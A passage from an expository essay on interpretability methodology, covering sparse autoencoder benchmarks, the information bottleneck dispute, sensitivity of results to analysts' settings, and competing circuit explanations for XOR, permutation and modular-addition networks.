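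SAEs did better at finding mistakes in datasets. One entry responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could also identify the mislabelled sentences, but the SAE entry was considerably more accurate on them, probably because logistic regression was trained partly on the wrong labels. Subhash and Josh add that SAEs made such problems much easier to spot in practice, because public tools for browsing their entries already existed.

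### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task with clear safety value, detecting harmful user requests. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. The team trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains.

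An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE entry could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 entries could, and it also did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected it to do better there than the ordinary probe, since using only a few entries should have given it less chance to learn irrelevant patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

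The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited when the team fixed a flaw in the data that they might never have noticed without the SAE. Early on, they saw that one of the SAE's most useful entries responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting those.

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research lower priority. They said this experiment alone would not have justified the change, but AxBench, the study of 113 datasets and another on unlearning had also reported poor results for SAEs. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour.

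### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underestimated SAEs by using badly labelled entries. Their objection is plausible. In the probing study, for instance, one entry identified Italian places almost perfectly, but a language model had labelled it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

They replaced these labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each SAE entry, they measured how often it was active in each post, and looked for the tag whose posts it matched best. They dropped rare tags and entries with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. Several settings differed from AxBench:

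| Setting | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | A sample of machine-written labels | The best matches between entries and human tags |
| Type of steering | Add the entry's direction to the activation | Hold the entry at a fixed value |
| SAEs | Ones with public labels | Sparser ones, with about 10 entries active per token |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

They also say that they tuned the steering strength for each entry, and that AxBench used one strength for all of them. The second claim seems to be a misreading, because Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept.

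With these changes, SAEs on the larger Gemma model roughly matched AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums, several times their original score. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random entries with the old labels and got results close to AxBench's, so the original finding was sound for typical entries. Using sparser SAEs made little difference, but the entries Jørgensen and Hansen had selected steered better than random ones even with the old labels. Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing and describing entries better.

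The result corrects AxBench, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's full title, which says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". SAEs still lost to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that this comparison is unfair because developers train models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to blame the theory, but it doesn't help someone choose a method. They also took the LoRA figure from AxBench without testing LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting improved on those concepts, possibly because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved as well. The SAE method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well. Because they kept only the best matches, the experiment doesn't show how often an SAE will have a good entry for a concept chosen in advance.

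### Why a true theory can produce a losing tool

Templeton and colleagues called dictionary learning "the natural approach" for anyone who believes that features are directions and outnumber dimensions. To predict that an SAE will beat a rival, however, we need at least five further premises:

1. The SAE finds the features that the network uses.
2. The concept in the task corresponds to one of those features, or to a few.
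3. The researcher can tell which SAE entries they are.
4. Using only a few entries helps more than the information lost by the SAE hurts.
5. The rival method leaves room for improvement.

Any of these can fail even if the theory is true. SAEs lose information. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe scored 0.048 lower on the new jailbreaks when trained on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations.

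The model's concepts may also differ from ours. In a discussion with Marks, an interpretability researcher who had questioned DeepMind's conclusions, one participant imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful intent" that almost matches harmful intent. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly but perform worse than a probe trained on human labels. A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post raised a related objection, that the study used the same layer for every task. If a concept had its own direction only in another layer, even a perfect SAE would miss it, while an ordinary probe could still detect it by combining many weaker clues.

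Marks also argued that a perfect list of a model's features might not produce better probes. The idea that a classifier generalises better if it depends on a few sensible concepts is a separate hypothesis that isn't really about SAEs. On the DeepMind task, even a perfect SAE could not have beaten the linear probe by a meaningful amount, because the probe had already scored above 0.999.

If features are directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, a linear probe with good labels should be able to find the right one. The success of linear probes therefore fits the hypothesis well. However, some of these tasks are easy without any theory, as AxBench's word-counting baseline shows.

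Losing to a simpler method should therefore change our view of the SAE much more than our view of the theory. Suppose each of the five premises has a 70% chance of holding if the theory is true and the earlier premises hold. If the theory is true, the SAE then wins with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If it would win 5% of the time when the theory is false, a reader who gives the theory a 50% chance should lower that only to 47% after a loss, but raise it to 77% after a win. Several losses are not much stronger evidence against the theory than one if they have the same cause, such as SAEs that recover features badly.

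The case against SAEs as a tool is stronger. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concept. If SAEs were a major advance, useful applications should also have been easier to find. Marks thought some of the blame belonged to interpretability in general. A linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain anything about the model, so when it does better, the task may not have needed interpretability.

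### How far a useful tool supports its theory

Even if a future SAE beat every rival, its success would not by itself show that we understand the network. Sharkey and colleagues count practical success as part of understanding a network only if it comes from knowledge of the network's mechanisms, and a tool can work for other reasons. For example, sailors can navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists.

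Philosophers have long argued about how strongly a theory's success supports it. Hilary Putnam thought that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Larry Laudan replied with a list of successful theories that turned out to be wrong, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. How strongly a tool's success supports the theory behind it depends on how likely the tool would be to succeed if the theory were false.

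For SAEs, the chance of a win under a false theory may be fairly high. In the discussion with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups. A shop can find it useful to group its customers this way without believing that the groups are the true kinds of customer. Similarly, an SAE could sort activations usefully without finding the directions the model uses. If the chance of a win under a false theory is 15% instead of 5%, a win raises the reader's confidence in the theory from 50% to only 53%, instead of 77%.

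Successful steering is better evidence, because the researcher changes the model and sees a specific effect. Jørgensen and Hansen chose entries mainly by which posts the entries responded to, and steering with many of them then pushed the model's writing towards the topic of those posts. This supports the claim that some concepts correspond to directions that affect the output. But like the success of linear probes, it isn't evidence that the model has more features than dimensions.

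To test superposition, researchers could compare two SAEs given the same data and tuning, one with many more entries than the layer has dimensions and one with no more entries than dimensions. If the larger SAE steered more accurately towards concepts chosen in advance, that would be some evidence for superposition. But a larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a good match by luck, so they would have to repeat the comparison on activations known to contain no more features than dimensions.

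## How results depend on hyperparameters and analysts' choices

Anyone comparing a large dictionary with a small one must choose two sizes, a sparsity penalty, a model, a layer and a way to score steering. Different choices might reverse the result. Some choices concern the network under study, such as its activation function (the nonlinear function f in each neuron), width, training data and random starting weights. Others are settings of the analysis tool, such as dictionary size. The rest concern the data, the metric and the threshold, such as how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. That threshold matters in the 2026 dispute over neurons.

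Results that vary between networks do the most damage to a theory about all networks. If a result changes with the dictionary size, a defender can blame the tool and hope that a better one will confirm the theory. If the tool is sound and the result appears in some networks but not others, then some networks lack the mechanism, and the theory is false as stated. Most studies can't detect this variation. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that circuit research usually examines a single model, often at a single point in its training. A circuit found in the smallest version of GPT-2 may not exist in the next size up, or in a copy trained from different starting weights.

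Researchers can also find it hard to tell whether a result depends on the network or on the tool, because they see the network only through the tool. The dispute over the information bottleneck theory shows how long it can take to find out.

### Mutual information and the two phases

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing tells us about another. For an input X and a layer's activations T, it is

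I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) ÷ (p(x)p(t))] = H(T) − H(T|X)

where the p's are probabilities, H(T) is our uncertainty about T, and H(T|X) is the uncertainty left once we know X. If X and T are unrelated, the mutual information is zero.

In an ordinary network, the input X fully determines a layer's activations T, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). With 4,096 equally likely inputs, a layer that gives each input different activations holds 12 bits of information about the input, because 2¹² = 4,096. A layer that only sorts the inputs into two equal groups holds 1 bit, which is enough for a yes-or-no labeling task if the groups match the labels.

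According to the theory, a good layer T keeps what it needs to predict the label Y and discards everything else about the input X. That is, it minimizes I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to information about the label.

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for this in small networks whose layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of twelve 0s and 1s. The activation function was tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. To calculate I(X;T) and I(T;Y), they sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins. They then plotted the two quantities against each other for every layer during training, using 50 sets of random starting weights. Both quantities rose quickly at first, which they called fitting. For most of the remaining training I(X;T) fell, which they called compression.

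Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought compression explained why networks do well on new examples, and they attributed compression to randomness in the training method. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, bases each change to the weights on a small random batch of examples. Once the network makes few errors, these changes are mostly noise. The weights then wander at random, which they thought erases irrelevant details of the input. They dismissed single neurons by the same reasoning. If the weights end up largely random, many different networks perform equally well, and no single neuron in any of them means much. They did say that someone should check the phases on larger problems.

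### Replacing tanh with ReLU

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the original result with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and with two other ways of estimating information.

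In exact arithmetic, a tanh network almost never gives two inputs identical activations, so the true value of I(X;T) in the 2017 experiment should have stayed at 12 bits throughout training. For continuous inputs, the true value is usually infinite. The finite, changing values in the plots came from sorting the activations into bins.

Saxe and colleagues showed the effect with a single hidden neuron, whose input X follows a bell curve and whose one weight is w. A simplified version uses four bins between −1 and 1 for tanh, and as many bins of the same width as necessary for ReLU. The information about the input is then:

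| Weight w | tanh neuron | ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 0.8 | 2.0 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 5 | 1.4 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 20 | 1.2 bits | 4.1 bits |

Weights tend to grow during training, so we can read the table from top to bottom as a training run. With a small weight, nearly all the tanh outputs fall into the two bins next to zero. At a weight of 0.8, they spread evenly over all four bins. With a large weight, they pile up in the two outer bins, near −1 and 1, and the measured information falls. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and keep spreading into new bins. The plot would show a clear compression phase for the tanh neuron, even though it still gives a different output for every input and so has discarded no information.

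Saxe and colleagues' experiments also contradicted the theory's claims that randomness in training causes compression and that compression makes networks generalize. Tanh networks compressed about as much when the researchers computed every update from the full dataset, which removes the randomness. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still did worse on new examples than on the training examples, while some networks without a compression phase did well on new examples.

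One experiment supported part of the original idea. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a network lost information about the irrelevant inputs. But it did so while it was still learning the relevant ones, and its total information about the input did not fall.

### The reply from the original authors

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on the conference paper's public review page with a comment titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" (quoted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). They wrote that Saxe's group did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and they presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe's group tried more estimators and still found no compression. Another team then applied a new estimator to the disputed ReLU example and found compression.

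Shwartz-Ziv later objected, in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), that Saxe and colleagues had used the same range of bins for every layer and stage of training, ending at the largest activation in any of them. ReLU activations vary greatly between layers and over time, so bins that suit one layer can be far too coarse for another. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the estimates to fit the activations and found compression without tanh.

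The objection to the bins is fair, but the studies Shwartz-Ziv cites do not support the original claim that compression is a general feature of training. In the adaptive study, compression did not always occur, and whether it did depended on the starting weights. In another, ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits compressed only when the researchers added a penalty on large weights.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, surveyed 20 sets of experiments. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv was an author of one of the five that did not. Geiger concluded that the plots often reflect the geometry of the activations. The estimated information falls if a network moves examples of the same class closer together than the width of a bin, or if all the activations shrink towards zero. Such clustering may be worth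 studying, but a network can cluster its inputs without losing any information about them. Geiger also found less evidence for the claim that compression improves performance on new examples than against it.

### Measuring without bins

Lorenzen and colleagues calculated the mutual information exactly, instead of estimating it, by training networks in which each neuron could take only 256 values. They rounded the activations during training, so the rounding was part of the network's computation.

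On the 2017 task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. A different network, which passed handwritten digits through a layer of two neurons, compressed slightly even with ReLU. More capable networks lost so little information that there was almost nothing to plot.

They also analysed ordinary networks using 30, 100 and 256 bins, and the results changed with the number of bins. With 30 bins, the estimated information about the label in the ReLU network was higher in a later layer than in an earlier one. This is mathematically impossible, because the network computes the later layer from the earlier one.

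Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the original finding was not merely an artifact of binning, and they agreed with Saxe and colleagues that some networks have no compression phase. Their method still requires choosing how many values a neuron can take. With standard 32-bit numbers, the layers lost almost no information.

The claim that all deep networks go through these two phases is therefore false. Whether a network compresses depends on the activation function, the task, any penalty on the weights and the measure used. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still lists conflicting findings, including one that ReLU networks compress if the task contains irrelevant information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a revised theory, but found no interpretable pattern for one kind of image network after switching from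 binning to another estimator. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), which Geiger co-wrote, calls many earlier analyses unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists. It also found that compression does not necessarily go with better performance on new examples.

Papers still repeat the original claim. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes fitting followed by compression as typical of training. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, cites the 2017 paper as confirming the two phases on a standard set of handwritten digits, but that experiment used strings of 0s and 1s.

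Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby checked for random variation by training from fifty sets of starting weights, more than most interpretability papers use, and other researchers reproduced the result without difficulty. But the original experiments held the activation function fixed, and it turned out to matter more than the starting weights.

### Grid cells in networks that learn to navigate

Computational neuroscientists had a similar dispute about grid cells, which are neurons in mammals' brains that fire when the animal is at locations that form a triangular grid. Several groups trained artificial networks to track their position from their speed and direction, and found units with similar patterns. This suggested that any system that learns to navigate develops grid cells, and perhaps that this is why brains have them.

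Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested the idea in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Nearly 90% learned to track their position, but only about 10% of those developed anything resembling grid cells. Most of the networks that did were trained to report their position by predicting the activity of artificial "place cells", each of which responds to one location. The researchers had to give these place cells a specific response curve and width, and small changes to the curve could make the grids disappear.

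The result refutes the claim that learning to navigate is enough to produce grid cells. The 10% figure depends on which settings the researchers included, and would have been higher if they had tried more variations on the successful design. It is not an estimate of how likely a brain is to develop grid cells.

### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared between runs. An older type of SAE was more consistent across runs than the newer type, even at the same level of sparsity.

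If a researcher published a list of entries from one of these SAEs as the model's features, training from another seed would have produced a mostly different list. Both lists might be useful, and some entries that appear in only one might be real features that the other run missed. But neither list can be a complete inventory of what the model represents.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues moved entries from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, which showed that its dictionary was incomplete. Others were finer versions of entries it already had. Large dictionaries also contain combinations of simpler features. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary, many of them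 split into parts. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into parts related to science, Germany and fame.

The penalty on active entries causes another problem, which David Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The SAE would need both entries to represent "short". If training adds the "starts with S" direction to the entry for "short", that entry is enough by itself, which lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. The "starts with S" entry then activates on most other words that start with S, but not on "short". Someone who read the passages that activate it would conclude that it detects words starting with S and would miss the exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not solve the problem.

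These findings seriously undermine the claim that an SAE lists a model's features. They are much weaker evidence against superposition, as are the results in which simpler methods outperform SAEs. Even if SAEs trained with different seeds agreed, the features they list could still be wrong, because the sparsity penalty causes absorption and could lead them all to make the same kind of mistake.

### Metrics and ablation methods

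The choice of metric can make an SAE look much better or worse. Researchers often replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and report the "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (loss with the layer's activations deleted − loss with the SAE) ÷ (loss with the activations deleted − original loss)

The share of loss that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers depends on how the analyst deletes the activations it reconstructs. Loss is the model's error in predicting text. In a discussion of *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, one commenter gives an example where the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 13 when the activations are deleted. The SAE recovers 10 of the 11 points of loss that deletion added, or 91%. But deleting the activations nearly destroys the model, so almost any reconstruction will score well. If a gentler deletion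 raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would recover 2 of 3 points, or 67%.

Bushnaq prefers to measure an SAE by the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as badly as the original model does with the SAE inserted. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from an OpenAI SAE with 16 million entries, which reduced performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the original's compute. The estimate is rough because it relies on general trends in how loss falls with compute, but it is more informative than a percentage whose baseline readers may not know.

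Circuit scores have the same weakness, because they depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders replaced activations with either averages or activations from another input, and removed either whole components or single connections. These seemingly minor choices had large effects on the scores of well-known circuits. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because each method tests the circuit on a slightly different task. For instance, replacement activations from sentences with the same structure still carry information about that structure, so the circuit does not have to compute it.

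Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda also found, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), that patching results can depend on how the input is corrupted. To find where a model stores a fact about the Eiffel Tower, researchers can corrupt the words "Eiffel Tower", then restore activations one part at a time until the right answer returns. They can corrupt the words by adding random noise or by swapping in the name of a different landmark. Adding noise pointed strongly to a group of MLP layers in the middle of the model, but the evidence for those layers was much weaker when the names were swapped. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping names because noise gives the model an input unlike its training data.

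The metric also mattered. Some attention heads push the model away from the right answer. A metric based on the answer's probability can miss them when that probability is already close to zero and has little room to fall.

### One BERT neuron in several datasets

A neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the text that researchers show it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that activated a neuron most in several datasets, including Wikipedia, novels and questions from the website Quora. The top sentences for one neuron had an obvious theme in one dataset and a different, equally obvious theme in another. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have had a convincing explanation and no evidence that it depended on the dataset.

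They traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A dataset's top sentences are the ones in its region that lie furthest along the neuron's direction. The illusion also appeared with directions that combined several neurons, including random ones, so it is not a reason to study directions instead of neurons.

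Researchers can guard against this with little extra work by forming an explanation on one dataset and using it to predict the neuron's activations on others, including on sentences that activate it weakly. If the predictions fail, the neuron may still have a single meaning broader than any of the themes, but the researchers have not found it yet.

### Running every defensible setting

Méloux and colleagues cite a 2020 neuroimaging study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and teams reached different conclusions. An interpretability paper typically reports the result of a single analysis.

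Psychologists use a method called multiverse analysis to show the results that other choices would have produced. Researchers list the choices that a competent critic could defend, run every combination and report all the results. They should write the list before seeing any scores.

Suppose a paper reports that a circuit recovers 87% of a model's performance on a task, and its authors regard 80% as enough to say that the circuit explains the behaviour. There are three defensible replacements for the rest of the model's activations: averages, activations from an altered input, or zeros. The researchers can remove heads or connections, and can score the result by the probability of the right answer or by its lead over the main wrong answer. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 runs. With invented scores, the results might be:

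| Replacement | Heads, lead | Heads, probability | Connections, lead | Connections, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 87% | 81% | 64% | 58% |
| Altered input | 84% | 76% | 61% | 55% |
| Zeros | 52% | 43% | 38% | 31% |

The headline figure is the highest of the 12 scores. Only three runs reach 80%, and the median is about 60%. Plotting the scores from lowest to highest, with the settings marked below each one, lets readers see the spread and what causes it. Removing connections instead of heads lowers the score by about 19 points on average, while the choice between averages and an altered input changes it by only 3 or 4.

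The authors might reasonably object to the zeros, as Redwood Research did, and the plot lets readers leave them out. Without the zeros, the claim holds in three of eight runs. It would be more accurate to claim that the circuit recovers 76% to 87% when researchers remove heads and 55% to 64% when they remove connections.

The share of successful runs isn't the probability that the claim is true, because the runs use the same model and often the same data, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. Authors can also raise this share by adding near-copies of a favourable setting. Random seeds should be tested separately, by repeating each of the 12 runs with several seeds, so that readers can distinguish an effect of the settings from chance.

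For a unifying theory, the list has to include different networks. Even if all 12 runs above had scored 87%, they would have tested only one circuit in one model. Large sweeps take a lot of compute for the biggest language models, but the networks in the 2017 experiment were so small that someone could have tried ReLU in an afternoon.

### When sensitivity is harmless

Some settings are wrong, and their results don't need to be explained or averaged with the others. Using 30 bins, for example, gave a later layer more information about the label than an earlier one, which showed that the estimate had failed. Sensitivity to settings also matters little if the score changes but the conclusion doesn't, or if the claim is only that something can happen. "Toy Models of Superposition" would prove that superposition can arise in training even if it had arisen under only one setting.

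Sensitivity to hyperparameters can even support a theory that predicts it. In the toy models, the number of features a network stores depends heavily on how sparse the features are, as the theory of superposition predicts. If networks stored the same number at every level of sparsity, that would be evidence against the theory.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had produced some of the earlier grid-cell networks, replied to Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete that their own 2019 mathematical analysis had already explained which kinds of place cells lead to grids, so the failures in the large sweep were no surprise. This is a good defence of their own theory, because the analysis came before the sweep. It does not defend the broader claim that grid cells come from learning to navigate, because according to the analysis, they also depend on the place cells.

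The information bottleneck theory did not explain why compression differed between the tanh and ReLU networks. Both learned the same task from the same 4,096 inputs, and the theory gave no reason for the activation function to matter. If networks compress only when the input contains irrelevant information, that could explain differences between tasks, but not the difference between these two networks.

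## Whether the evidence fits only one explanation

A result can hold under every reasonable change of settings and still fit more than one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one under consideration that fits the evidence. If several fit equally well, the evidence gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### A small network with two explanations

Suppose a network receives two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The network has four hidden neurons:

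P = ReLU(A − B)

Q = ReLU(B − A)

R = ReLU(A + B)

S = ReLU(A + B − 1)

It answers yes when P + Q + R − 2S is greater than 0.5.

| A | B | P + Q | R − 2S | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A researcher who studies P and Q could say that P detects A without B, Q detects B without A, and the network answers yes if either is active. Another who studies R and S could say that R detects A, B or both, S detects only both together, and the network answers yes if R is active but S is not. Each pair gives the right answer for all four combinations of A and B when we delete the other pair, so both circuits get a perfect score.

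More data would not help, because there are no other inputs to test. The network computes the answer twice, and the only mistake would be to call either pair "the" circuit.

Too little data causes a different problem. If the researchers never tried setting both inputs to 1, R alone would also look like a perfect circuit. Testing that case would refute this explanation, because R would be 2 and the answer would be yes.

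Even with all four inputs, we can't tell whether the output step checks for "R but not S" or for "exactly one of R and S". These rules differ only when S is active and R is not, which never happens. An intervention can force that state. With P and Q deleted, setting R to 0 and S to 1 gives a total of −2, so the answer is no, which fits "R but not S". But this result comes from a state that the network never reaches by itself.

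### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of some very small networks. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

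They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. They tried the two algorithms from the example above. Both fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways, and in each case swapping activations between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted. Strict causal tests therefore did not single out one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

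These counts exaggerate the problem. In the four-neuron example, six of the 15 possible groups of neurons answer correctly on every input, but four of the six add unnecessary neurons to one of the two pairs. Some of the readings that Méloux and colleagues list differ only in what a neuron would do in a state that never occurs. In one network, two of the "different" algorithms use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. Removing such duplicates would lower the counts a lot but would still leave more than one explanation, because the two XOR algorithms have different intermediate steps.

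Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always work either, since the circuit made of P and Q is as simple as the one made of R and S. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. That is reasonable for an engineer, but a theory that all networks work a certain way needs evidence against the alternatives.

### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

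Researchers have disagreed about real networks for the same reason. A permutation is a way of rearranging items, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. Five items have 120 permutations, so a network that learns to combine pairs of them has only 14,400 possible inputs, and researchers can test them all.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The account predicted 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs using just two families of matrices. Deleting what the researchers classed as noise did no harm, while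 deleting the parts they considered important ruined performance. They concluded that networks consistently learn this algorithm, though the choice of matrices varies between networks.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case. They thought the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move item 5 to place 1.

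One example shows how this could work. The first permutation moves item 5 to one of five places, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on which. The second permutation moves an item from one of those places to place 1, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on where that item was. If the two places match, the numbers cancel and item 5 ends up in place 1. If the neuron is active, item 5 must have ended up somewhere else. Enough neurons of this kind, covering all 25 combinations of item and place, determine the answer.

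Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence that networks multiply matrices fits their own coset account equally well, because a network that counts how many cosets two permutations share will also produce outputs that correlate with the matrix predictions. They then tested their account with interventions on 128 networks. As they expected, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the networks' errors smaller, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

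Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how neurons work together. In their explanation, the network stores a set of vectors that the permutations rearrange among themselves. The simplest set for five items has five evenly spaced vectors, and the network needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. This also explained why networks learned one family of matrices much more often than another of the same size. The rarer family's smallest set has ten vectors, so it needs at least 100 neurons.

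They tested the explanations by turning each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make a faster check possible. For 45 of the 100 networks they trained, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half, it gave no guarantee. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network, but this is only weak evidence against it, since they may have translated it into a program too cautiously.

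The more damaging result came from repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, which changed the results in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results were not strong evidence for it, because a network that worked differently could also produce them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue for community auditing in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Even after three papers on one-hidden-layer networks, where researchers can test every input, the best explanation covers only about half of the networks.

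### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer seemed to do this by placing each number on a circle and adding the angles. Chughtai and colleagues treated this method as a special case of their matrix algorithm.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported a second algorithm, called the pizza. A pizza network adds the two points on the circle as vectors. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 give a vector that points to 3, halfway between them. The vector for 1 and 5 also points to 3, and the vector for 8 and 10 points to 9. Each pair adds up to 6 on the clock, and all three vectors lie on the line through 3 and 9, so the network can get the answer from the line. The vector gets shorter as the two numbers move apart, and vanishes when they are on opposite sides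 of the circle. A pizza network's activations should therefore depend on the distance between the numbers, while a clock network's should not.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that the supposed clock networks also depended on the distance, which challenged what had looked like a clear case of similar networks learning different algorithms for the same task. They examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In each, they took a group of neurons tuned to the same circle and found that two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs. Both networks formed the same disc, the shape that adding vectors produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in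 practice.

An earlier paper by some of the same people, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argued that clocks and pizzas carry out the same abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. So networks may use only one algorithm rather than several, and the first one researchers found may have been a wrong description of it.

The evidence that the clocks and pizzas are alike is strong, but the claim of a universal algorithm depends on a loose definition of "the same algorithm". A fourth design, which keeps the two numbers separate at first, learned a doughnut shape instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same solution because flattening the doughnut in a particular way gives the disc. Anyone who claims that networks converge on one algorithm should say beforehand how much two solutions can differ and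 still count as the same.

### Learned interventions and dormant pathways

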